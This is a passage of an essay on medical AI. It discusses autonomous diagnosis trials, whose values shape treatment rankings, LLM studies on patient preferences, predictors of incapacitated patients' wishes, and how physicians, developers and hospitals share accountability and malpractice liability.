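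Defenders of the principle should also acknowledge that it can lead to more wrong diagnoses. In the earlier invented example of 400 patients, AI alone made the right diagnosis for 360 and clinicians with AI for 345, so insisting on a human decision would mean 15 more wrong diagnoses. That might be a reasonable trade if patients care enough about having a human decide. Whyte asked in Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would say no today, but they might answer differently if they knew that the LLM missed fewer heart attacks.

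Abramoff and Char (2024), in *What Do We Do with Physicians When Autonomous AI-Enabled Workflow is Better*, discuss what would then be left for physicians, at a time when clinical labor is costly and scarce. Michael Abramoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company behind the autonomous retinal system that the FDA authorized after the trial of 900 people with diabetes. The paper is about the whole workflow, from the appointment to the result, which can be better even if the software reads each image no more accurately than a specialist.

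In the ACCESS trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues randomized 164 young people with diabetes, who need regular eye exams and often miss them. One group had an autonomous AI exam during an ordinary diabetes visit, and the other got a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes in its survey of such systems, but only 22% of the referred group did so within six months. Most of the referred group therefore went without any judgment of their eyes, human or machine, during that time.

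In that trial, young people with abnormal results still needed an eye specialist to examine and treat them. The AI took over deciding who should see a specialist, which gives specialists more time for patients who have the disease. A similar division of work might work elsewhere in medicine where physicians are scarce and the task is narrow. It would be harder for the woman with abdominal pain, because someone has to examine her before anyone knows which specialist she needs. A physician who no longer makes diagnoses may not know what to feel for.

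## Whether ethical reasoning about patients can be handed over

Even if an AI made every diagnosis correctly and predicted exactly what each treatment would do, someone would still have to decide which result was worth having and what it was worth putting the patient through to get it. Many programs already have part of that decision built in, without any indication that it is there.

### The values inside a ranking

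Two women have the same incurable cancer. Without chemotherapy, each can expect 10 months of fairly good health. With it, each can expect 14 months, but nausea will spoil the first 6. To learn how each woman weighs these options, a physician can ask how many good months she would accept in exchange for the 6 bad ones.

The first woman wants as much time as possible with a new grandchild, and says 5. Chemotherapy is then worth 5 + 8 = 13 good months to her, compared with 10 without it. The second is a cook who has dreaded nausea since an earlier round of treatment. She says 1, so chemotherapy is worth only 1 + 8 = 9 good months. The first should have chemotherapy and the second should not, although their tumors and prognoses are identical.

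A program that ranks treatments by survival puts chemotherapy first for both women. In effect, it counts a month of nausea the same as a good month, though neither woman sees them as equal. A physician could confirm that every survival figure is accurate and still miss this assumption.

Setting an alert's threshold involves the same kind of choice. The 74-year-old woman's irregular pulse raises her risk of stroke, and an anticoagulant would lower that risk but could make her bleed. Suppose the drug prevents half of all strokes and causes one serious bleed a year in every 100 patients. If software recommends it once the yearly risk of stroke reaches 2%, the drug prevents one stroke for each serious bleed it causes at that threshold, so whoever set the threshold treated the two as equally bad. A patient who thinks a stroke is four times as bad as a bleed should start the drug at a risk of 0.5%,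 while one who has nearly bled to death and thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke should wait until 4%.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, argued that systems like these could bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for their patients. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. The ranking put longer disease-free survival first for every patient. Nothing in it showed doctors and patients that this was a choice of priority, so they could easily mistake the ranking for the right answer.

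A doctor could go through the list with the patient and bring in her preferences then. McDougall thought this was too late, because the patient would be reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's priorities. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had confused evidence-based advice with decision-making, and had overlooked how machine learning could make medicine more personal by drawing on large amounts of data.

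Di Nucci's distinction is sound, but it protects patients only if physicians treat the output as advice. The trials show that they often adopt it even when it is wrong. More data might reveal which of the two women will suffer worse nausea, but no amount of data about their tumors will show that one of them is willing to put up with it.

### Asking patients and adjusting the output

McDougall's remedy was "value-flexible" AI, which ranks treatments according to the individual patient's values. Statisticians have begun to develop methods for doing this. *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a patient's preference as a hidden quantity and estimates it from answers to a questionnaire, much as an exam estimates ability. The estimate determines how a treatment rule balances one outcome against another, such as when a physician is considering opioids for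 pain.

A physician can tell an LLM what the patient wants. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether this changes the model's recommendations. Basu gave four LLMs a cancer case and a heart case, each with a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. All four acknowledged the patient's values every time. But when the models rated how aggressive their recommendations were from 1 to 5, the statements changed those ratings by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Instructing one model to list the patient's values before answering didn't make it more responsive to them.

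A small shift may be appropriate, since someone with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever they think about longevity. No physicians answered the same cases for comparison. The study was a pilot with two cases, and developers have since released newer models. Still, it shows that a sentence acknowledging the patient's values is poor evidence that those values affected the advice. A physician can test this by entering the opposite preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

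If nobody enters a preference, the model's defaults determine its answer. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) estimated those defaults from 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Twelve LLMs answered every case ten times, and 25 US physicians answered each case once. The researchers then worked out how much weight the answers gave to four principles common in medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

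The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Each LLM, by contrast, nearly always gave the same answer when asked again. Eight of the twelve LLMs had priorities within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

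The percentages are rough. When other physicians relabeled which principles each option served, the top-ranked principle changed for half of the models, although the models furthest from the physicians mostly stayed the same. A single physician asked ten times might well have given the same answer each time, so the LLMs' consistency is less odd than it looks. But an LLM can advise many more patients than one physician can. Patients who dislike a doctor's priorities can find another doctor, while a hospital system that installs one LLM applies the same priorities to all its patients.

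### What the physician is there to do

How much ethical reasoning about patients a machine could take over depends on what physicians are supposed to contribute. In 1992, Linda Emanuel and Ezekiel Emanuel, who now argues for autonomous AI, described four models of the physician-patient relationship.

In the paternalistic model, the physician decides what is best and encourages the patient to agree. A program can do this easily, and one that ranks chemotherapy first for every patient comes close to doing so. In the informative model, the physician supplies the facts and the patient chooses according to her values. An LLM with accurate figures and unlimited time might do this better than a physician with ten minutes.

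But Nir Ben-Moshe's essay on the Blog of the APA explains why many ethicists, the Emanuels among them, rejected the informative model. Physicians can't avoid value judgments when they present facts, and patients don't always have settled values or choose in line with the ones they have. The cook may be refusing chemotherapy because a drug caused terrible nausea years ago, even though better remedies now exist. In the interpretive model, the physician helps her work out what she cares about and which treatment fits it.

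Much of that is conversation, and an LLM could ask the cook what she remembers, tell her what has changed and check whether she still feels the same. It would need to avoid nudging her toward its own defaults. That is hard to guarantee, as it is with physicians too.

The Emanuels favored the deliberative model, in which the physician also discusses with the patient which health-related values are worth pursuing and may try to persuade her. When a physician argues for a view of what matters in life, the patient hears one person's opinion, and the next physician may hold another. An LLM can argue too, but it could press the same view on millions of people, so its consistency is most worrying in this part of the physician's role.

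Ben-Moshe thinks a physician should be something like a friend to the patient, and cites Timothy Quill's account of a patient he called Diane. She had leukemia and a 25% chance of survival, and she refused treatment. Quill had known her for years and had seen her overcome alcoholism and depression, so he expected her to change her mind. Over several meetings, he gradually changed his own mind instead. When she raised the idea of ending her own life, he talked it through with her and told her where to find information. He also wanted to be sure that despair wasn't distorting her judgment.

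An LLM could have asked Diane every question that Quill asked, and could even have had a record of her earlier struggles. But part of what Diane received was the attention of someone who cared whether she lived and found her decision hard to accept. Someone who thinks medicine exists to provide accurate advice will regard this attention as a kindness that wasn't essential, while someone who thinks it exists to provide relationships like theirs will think that an AI with equally good advice would have replaced the very thing medicine is for.

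Ben-Moshe argues that whether AI will extend physicians or make them obsolete depends on what medicine is for. A patient might ask a surgeon to remove a healthy leg because it has always felt alien to her. If medicine's purpose is to satisfy patients' preferences, a program that measured hers accurately could decide whether to operate. Many physicians would say that removing a healthy leg isn't what medicine is for, even if she would be happier. Ben-Moshe thinks physicians, other professionals and patients construct medicine's norms together, starting from the aim of benefiting people who need treatment. A program could apply such norms, but it's less clear that it could help make them, since it is neither a patient nor answerable to one.

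The choice between extension and substitution could also be a false one. If AI did most of the diagnosing, physicians might have time for several long conversations with a patient like Diane. They would lose the work that now defines them but come closer to an ideal of the physician that dates back to ancient Greece. Hospitals could instead use the time to book more appointments.

### Predicting the wishes of patients who can't speak

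*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a patient who, unlike Quill's patient Diane, cannot be asked what she wants. S, a 26-year-old woman, collapses at home when her heart stops. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

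In many countries, the surrogates who decide for S are supposed to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would choose if she could. Surrogates guessed wrong about a third of the time in 16 studies that David Shalowitz and colleagues combined in 2006. The studies asked people what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates, mostly close relatives, to predict their answers. According to Earp and colleagues, surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, and many find the responsibility distressing.

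*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical alternative that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their characteristics and the treatments they would want, then using the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. Georg Starke and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, using data on 1,811 people in Switzerland. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that it predicted with up to 70.6% accuracy whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and that it was more accurate than their partners.

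That is an improvement, but the predictor was still wrong about roughly three people in ten on a single question. Accuracy figures like this also need a baseline. If 65% of people want resuscitation, a program that answers "yes" for everyone is right 65% of the time without using any information about them.

Earp and colleagues propose a more personal predictor, an LLM further trained on the patient's own emails, health records, social media posts and answers to questionnaires. Surveys might show that most women like S would refuse tube feeding, while an LLM trained on her own writing might predict that she would want it. In a later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that they have yet to complete and test a detailed prototype.

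In the meantime, Earp and colleagues point to a simulation by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, in which LLMs were given two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and then answered surveys in their place. The LLMs matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but the 85% is relative to how often people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of them, the LLM is right 68% of the time, which is about how often surrogates are right. The surveys also weren't about medical treatment, so the comparison can't show whether an LLM or a surrogate would do better for S.

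### Autonomy and authenticity

Even an accurate predictor might fail to respect the patient. One objection is that decisions about a patient should follow from her own values, not from what people of her age, race or income tend to want. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls this a key limitation of survey-based predictors. Training a predictor on the patient's own words largely answers this objection.

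Other critics, including Starke and Ralf Jox, reply that an LLM still can't understand the reasons behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer with the example of a grandfather who said he wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of recovery. A relative who reports this without knowing why he felt that way still helps the doctors respect his wishes. This answer is convincing when the patient has addressed the situation he is now in. When he hasn't, somebody has to extend his views to a new case, and then it matters a great deal whether he refused treatment because he feared pain or because he didn't want to be a burden.

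The objection from authenticity is that people use social media to show the life they want others to see, so a predictor trained on their posts might learn that image rather than their actual preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that other data sources are available, and that people also present a polished version of themselves when they discuss future care with a doctor. Both points are fair, but a patient who talks to a doctor about ventilators at least knows what the conversation is for, while someone who posts a joke about never wanting to grow old doesn't expect it to be used as evidence about tube feeding.

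Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude sources they don't want used. They cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still put their family's involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. This suggests that many people care more about getting the right result than about who reaches it, although people who say so in a survey might be less willing to hand over their emails.

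But if patients have to give permission in advance, doctors could ask them about treatment at the same time. One critic argues that an advance directive, a written statement of a person's wishes, is simpler than a predictor and does the job better. Earp and colleagues respond that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write one, and that directives often don't cover what happens. They like another critic's suggestion that a predictor could draft a directive for the person to correct while they still can. This may be the best use of the idea, because the patient can say where the prediction is wrong.

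Some critics would refuse the technology altogether. In *Medical Science Shouldn't Platform Automating End-of-Life Care*, the linguist Emily Bender (2024) attacked an article in which three physicians imagined predicting patients' choices from records such as church attendance, donations and travel. She argued that this would require pervasive surveillance of the population, and that the physicians were wrong to treat the technology as inevitable. Her doubt that AI could ever make such predictions looks weaker since the Swiss study, which used survey answers people had volunteered. Her objection to surveillance applies however accurate the predictions are, and it is a strong reason to limit predictors to data patients choose to provide.

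### Predicting, advising and having the standing to decide

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor addresses only the factual question.

Suppose a predictor gives a 60% chance that S would want the feeding to stop. Her family still has to decide whether 60% is enough. If letting her die against her wishes would be twice as bad as keeping her alive against them, they should stop feeding her only if the chance exceeds two-thirds. The predictor could estimate how S would have compared the two mistakes, but someone would still have to decide how far to rely on that estimate.

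The factual question is also less clear than it seems. A patient with a morbid fear of needles might refuse an injection that she would, on reflection, want. Earp and colleagues say their predictor should follow her deeper values rather than the choice she would actually make. This is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers usually check predictions against what people say they would choose, so a prediction that correctly discounted her fear would count as an error.

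In 2022, Lukas Meier and colleagues described METHAD, a program meant to advise on what is right rather than predict what someone wants. A user enters the features of a case, such as whether the patient can make decisions and how much a treatment is likely to help. The program represents these as a network of linked factors, grouped under doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, and calculates how strongly the case favors the treatment. Meier and colleagues used machine learning to adjust the strength of the links until the results resembled ethicists' conclusions in past cases.

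METHAD has an advantage over an ethics committee, because anyone can change one feature of a case and see how that affects the advice. But the three principles don't come with a ranking, so METHAD had to learn one from past cases. If it agrees with ethicists about a new case, it has reproduced their priorities. Its training data can't show whether those priorities are right, and no scan or other test can settle whether a hospital should override a frightened patient's refusal.

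Standing to decide is the right to make a decision that others must respect, and being accurate doesn't give someone that right. S's closest friend may know S's wishes better than S's husband does, and he would be wise to ask the friend, but that knowledge doesn't entitle the friend to overrule him. Diane was entitled to refuse treatment even if a program could have shown that most people in her position later regret refusing. A physician may have good reason to defer to a more accurate system about whether an artery is blocked, but that is no reason to let the system decide whether the patient should have surgery.

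Some ethicists have argued that a predictor should replace the family if it proves more accurate and less biased. The best argument for this is that relatives decide only because they are supposed to choose as the patient would, so the decision should pass to whatever predicts her choice better. But relatives also have to live with the decision, and they can ask questions, object to the doctors' plan and change their minds when her condition changes. A patient who would still prefer to rely on a predictor could say so in advance, and following it would then respect her own decision. If she never said so, someone else would have to give the predictor the authority to decide.

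Recent statements that such decisions must stay human are mostly about who has the standing to make them. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). Kao (2025), writing as editor of the AMA Journal of Ethics in *What Makes a Good Physician?*, argued that letting opaque systems wholly replace physicians' skill and judgment would not serve society. Kao also admitted that it would be self-serving for a physician to argue that AI could never replace physicians.

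Both call for human oversight, which is a weaker requirement than it sounds. A hospital committee could meet it by reviewing a predictor's record once a year, even if no member had ever heard of S.

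## Whether accountability has to rest with a clinician

Suppose a program concludes that the 74-year-old woman has gastritis, the physician agrees, and she goes home and dies of a blocked artery. Her family will want someone to be accountable. Many physicians regard this need for accountability as the best reason to keep a clinician in charge, because it applies even if clinicians are no more accurate than AI. But "accountable" can mean at least four different things, and only some of them require a clinician.

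### Four meanings of accountability

- **Causing the outcome.** The program's answer, the physician's decision to discharge the woman and the hospital's decision to buy the program all contributed to her death. Software can be accountable in this sense, as a faulty brake can.
- **Being blameworthy.** People usually deserve blame only if they could have known better and acted differently. Few philosophers think current software can deserve blame. They disagree about whether a company can deserve it separately from the people who work there, but most people would blame a hospital that ignored repeated reports of missed cases.
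- **Owing an explanation.** The family can ask the physician why she was sent home, the hospital why it chose the program, and the developer how it tested the program. An LLM can produce an explanation, but it doesn't owe anyone one.
- **Owing compensation.** Software has no money, so a person or an organization has to pay. Companies, hospitals and their insurers can usually pay more than a physician can.

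One person can be accountable in some of these ways and not in others. A physician who accepts a diagnosis of gastritis without examining the patient is blameworthy even if the patient does have gastritis and recovers. New Zealand's public scheme compensates people injured by medical treatment whether or not anyone was at fault. Courts in the United States mostly require fault before a physician has to pay, so blame and compensation are harder to separate there.

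### Parsons and Rodman's argument

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defended the clinician's role in Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2026. Rodman was a senior author of the emergency room study in which o1-preview outdid two physicians, and the pair accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. They locate the clinician's lasting role in accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes the main steps of their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

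1. Managing a patient's care has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks this patient should accept.
2. Good care often departs from the technically correct answer, and someone must answer for the departure.
3. A clinician really owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome.
4. AI has nothing to lose, so it can't own a decision.
5. Clinicians must therefore keep responsibility for management decisions, however accurate AI becomes.

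The first premise is true of decisions that depend on the patient's values, but not of every management decision. When a scan shows a blocked artery in a patient who wants to live, leaving it blocked is wrong. Rodman's own study scored physicians and models on what to do next in five cases, which would make no sense if every plan were equally good. The study doesn't refute the premise, because a scoring guide can accept several good plans. But even when there is no single correct plan, some plans are worse than others, and AI may be better at avoiding those.

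The second premise begins with Parsons and Rodman's sound observation that trials and guidelines reflect the populations researchers studied, while many patients have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or different goals. Andrade's patient who can't afford a colonoscopy is a good example. A clinician who starts with a noninvasive test instead should be able to explain that choice.

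But someone must also answer for following a guideline that didn't suit the patient. If a physician gives a standard dose to someone whose kidneys can't clear the drug, the guideline is not much of an excuse. The premise should therefore cover every management decision. It is also only that *someone* must answer. The prescribing physician never sees an infusion being mixed, and if it is mixed wrongly, the hospital pharmacy answers for it. Parsons and Rodman therefore need a further reason why the treating clinician must be the one who answers.

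Parsons and Rodman find that reason in ownership, and their third premise counts against clinicians who merely sign as well as against AI working alone. Suppose a hospital asks one physician to approve 240 AI treatment plans in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. The physician's name is on every order, and a court might hold the physician liable for any of them. But the physician owns hardly any of these decisions by Parsons and Rodman's standard, because two minutes is too short to reason about a complicated patient.

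To reason about a decision, a clinician also needs information they can assess. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI for clinical decisions should give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". The model that detects a weak heart from an ECG doesn't meet that standard at the bedside, although a cardiologist can check its result with an ultrasound. For some tools, then, the clinician can be accountable for the decision to act on an output without being accountable for the output itself.

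The argument from the clinician's personal stake is harder to defend. Parsons and Rodman write that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". That is very likely true, but the difference isn't always an improvement. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practiced defensive medicine, such as ordering tests mainly to protect themselves.

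The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied how the threat of a lawsuit affects care by comparing active-duty American service members, who could not sue over their treatment in military hospitals, with relatives treated in the same hospitals, who could. In 2019 they reported that this immunity reduced the intensity of hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The physicians still had their careers, their consciences and their patients' good opinion at stake, so the study doesn't show that a personal stake is useless, but it suggests that legal liability may be the part of that stake patients need least.

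Parsons and Rodman also mention that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will think about which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. A good family doctor does this, but most radiologists and emergency physicians seldom see a patient twice, and few people would conclude that they can't be accountable. The wish to preserve a relationship can also distort a decision, as when a physician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold because the patient expects one.

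The fourth premise is true of software, but the company that sells the software and the hospital that installs it both have money and reputations to lose. The argument shows that software can't replace the clinician as the one held accountable. To reach their conclusion, Parsons and Rodman would also have to show that no organization could either.

### The AMA's framework and its request for a shield

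The AMA published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* in August 2026 with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital tools in health care. The AMA names five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians:

- preserving trust through human connection
- demonstrating and promoting clinical judgment
- leading the evolution of medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
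- advancing the profession, which includes training future physicians

The framework places accountability under clinical judgment. It predicts that patients will keep relying on physicians for "the synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. It also recommends that medical educators preserve the independent expertise physicians need to oversee AI and remain accountable. But it doesn't define accountability or explain why an organization couldn't supply it.

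The framework is more flexible than its title suggests, since some of the work physicians now do is expected to pass to other professionals, patients or technology. Payerchin (2026), in *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace*, notes that a companion roadmap also sets goals for those other groups. However, physicians would help decide which work they keep, and they have an obvious interest in that decision.

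The workshop behind the framework started from the premise that some responsibilities must stay with physicians. According to the Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda for May 21, 2026, participants were to set out physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities" and to clarify how judgment, accountability and trust change but "remain central". The framework is therefore good evidence of which responsibilities the profession wants to keep, but weaker evidence that only physicians could carry them out.

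Two months later the AMA addressed who should pay. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes a plan from October that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The plan also opposes indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make the customer cover the vendor's losses. Under such a clause, a clinic that buys a faulty program could have to pay for the harm the program causes.

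In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA would hold hospitals, insurers or vendors responsible for harmful errors by any product they require physicians to use.

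It looks inconsistent to say in August that physicians supply the accountability machines can't, and in November that physicians shouldn't be liable for the machines' mistakes. Separating the four meanings of accountability resolves part of the conflict. A physician could explain a decision to the patient's family and accept blame for any carelessness, while the developer pays for a defect the physician couldn't have found. But if physicians' accountability is real because they have a stake in the outcome, as Parsons and Rodman believe, protecting them from liability removes some of that stake.

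The shield also depends heavily on the words "as intended". A developer could instruct clinicians to verify every output. A physician who missed an error would then not have used the product as intended, and would lose the protection. A law of this kind would have to specify how much checking a physician can reasonably do in the time available.

### Responsibility gaps, crumple zones and liability sinks

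In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, meaning that they can cause harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behavior. An engineer who writes every rule of a program meets that condition. But when a program learns its own rules from data, its maker and its user may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they cause.

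The argument is most persuasive about blame for a single mistake. A developer may have had no way to know that the program would misread this woman's symptoms, but can know from testing that it misses, say, 5 blocked arteries in every 100. Drug makers likewise know how often a drug causes liver damage without knowing which patients it will harm. Someone who knowingly imposes a risk on many people can fairly be asked to justify it and to compensate those it harms, even if the individual mistakes were unpredictable.

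A gap in blame isn't unique to AI either. Patients sometimes die even though everyone treated them carefully, and then nobody deserves blame. But a system that let people avoid blame they deserve would be troubling. For example, a hospital might install a program without testing it on its own patients and then call the resulting deaths unforeseeable.

Contracts, rather than the technology itself, can create a gap in accountability. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the software's developer was not liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. If the doctor in a similar case had no reasonable way to spot the error, the doctor would not be negligent, the developer would have disclaimed responsibility for the decision, and the family might receive nothing from either.

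The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite outcome, in which blame lands on the wrong person. She calls that person, who happened to be closest, a "moral crumple zone". They absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They then made things worse by cutting back the emergency water. The operators made mistakes, but the designers had given them a light that didn't show whether the valve was shut. Much of the public blame still fell on the operators.

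A physician can be in a similar position. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts point to software that misjudges how urgent a case is without the attending physician knowing. The AMA adds that a plausible recommendation could be based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician sees a recommendation that looks sensible, as the operators saw a reassuring light, and may have no way to check what went into it.

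Tom Lawton, a British intensive care physician, and colleagues wrote in the Future Healthcare Journal in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. They thought that the usual arrangement, in which AI recommends and a clinician approves, reduces the clinician to a sense check on the machine but leaves them legally answerable for the result. They added that it takes clinicians away from working out with patients what the patients want, which clinicians do well, and that involvement in a harmful error can hurt the clinician too.

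Some rules already hold physicians responsible for features of software they didn't design. A US rule against discrimination in health care requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, according to the AMA, which opposed the provision. Researchers needed a large set of records to show that one widely used program underestimated the needs of Black patients. A physician in a small practice could hardly have found that out alone, although they could have asked the vendor whether anyone had checked.

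However, physicians are not always helpless. The careful physician in the earlier example noticed that gastritis didn't explain the woman's irregular pulse, and the hurried one could have noticed it too. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's position that physicians shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. How fair this is depends on the case, because physicians control how they examine a patient but not what is in a training set.

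### Developers and hospitals that answer for AI

Some makers of autonomous systems have offered to accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which Michael Abramoff founded, has said that it accepts responsibility for its retinal system's diagnoses when clinics use the system correctly, and it carries malpractice insurance. The AMA has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. Doctronic, whose software renews some prescriptions in Utah, has also bought malpractice insurance that covers its AI.

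The arrangement suits the retinal system because no one in the clinic could answer for its reading. An assistant takes the photographs, and a primary care physician generally can't grade them. Making that physician liable would turn them into a liability sink, someone held responsible for a result they can't check. The company is better placed to answer for the reading because it chose the training data, set the threshold and measured the error rate.

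A measured error rate also lets an insurer set a price. Suppose clinics examine 100,000 people with diabetes, 20,000 of whom have the eye disease. At the trial's sensitivity of 87.2%, the system misses 2,560 of them. Most will come to little harm if someone examines them again within a year. If 1 in 1,000 of the missed patients wins $300,000, the claims cost about $8 per examination. If 1 in 100 does, they cost about $77, which might make the service unaffordable. Apart from the sensitivity, these figures are invented, but they suggest why a company can make such an offer more easily for a system that detects one disease than for an LLM that answers any medical question.

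Insurance covers compensation if the company stays in business and its policy is large enough. Insurance alone doesn't give a patient an explanation, but the company could provide much of it by recording each output, reporting how often the system fails and investigating serious errors, much as airlines and aircraft makers have to cooperate with accident investigators. Such an investigation can show why the system missed a diagnosis, which the physician who followed its advice usually can't do.

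Hospitals can answer for other choices, such as which program to buy, where to set its threshold and how many cases each physician must review. A hospital that allows two minutes per patient has made careful review impossible, and it would be odd to blame only the physician who failed to do it. In the United States, hospitals can already be liable for the negligence of physicians they employ, so making them answer for AI they require physicians to use would extend that principle.

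Each group tends to prefer that another group pay. The AMA looks to developers and hospitals, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems, and the developer in Alabama pointed to the doctors. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. He said some problems remain difficult, such as dividing responsibility when several companies built a system and proving fault inside an opaque model. As recently as August, Axios described liability for AI errors as largely unaddressed.

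### How jurors see a physician who disagreed with AI

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues had 2,000 American adults read about a physician who chose a dose of a cancer drug after getting advice from an AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the patient was harmed.

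Participants judged a physician who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose more favorably than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving standard care did not protect the physician in the same way. Parsons and Rodman say that good physicians sometimes depart from the technically correct answer. These results suggest that doing so is riskiest for the physician when the guideline and the AI agree.

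In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants to read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and to say whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, and only the AI's role varied.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
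|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

A radiologist who overlooked what the AI had found did much worse than one who worked without AI. An AI that missed the same thing helped the radiologist little, if at all. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which tended to help the radiologist.

It can be reasonable to hold a radiologist to a higher standard after an AI's warning, since the radiologist had a reason to look again. But lawsuits arise from only some of the disagreements between radiologist and AI. Suppose an AI marks possible bleeds on 100 scans, and a radiologist dismisses 80 of the marks and is right about 79. Only the remaining patient has a missed bleed to sue over, and jurors who hear only that the AI found it may conclude that the radiologist ignores good advice. A radiologist who wants to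 avoid court would order further tests for most of the 80, which costs money and delays care for others.

The participants in both experiments read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other. A defense lawyer would surely tell them how many false marks the AI makes. The percentages may not hold in real trials, but physicians can feel pressure to agree with the AI without knowing the exact odds.

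The liability shield the AMA wants could increase that pressure, because it would protect a physician who follows an AI's advice as intended but might not protect one who rejects it after careful thought. A law meant to support judgment should also protect a physician who overrules the AI for recorded, medically sensible reasons, even if the AI turns out to be right.

### Malpractice law and the disappearing diagnostician

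Malpractice law compares a physician's conduct with a standard of care, roughly what a competent physician would have done. *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 paper by the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau, argues that once a machine is demonstrably better than physicians at a kind of diagnosis, that standard will come to require using it. Hospitals and physicians who diagnosed without it could lose malpractice suits when something went wrong.

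They expect a physician and a machine to do best together at first, because the two make different mistakes. As the machine improves, the physician contributes less, and a physician who overrules it is "taking a terrible malpractice risk". Hospitals then have little reason to pay for the physician. Demand for specialists in that field falls, fewer young physicians train in it, and the ability to diagnose without the machine fades. This can happen without legislation, because each hospital is protecting itself and each patient is getting the more accurate diagnosis.

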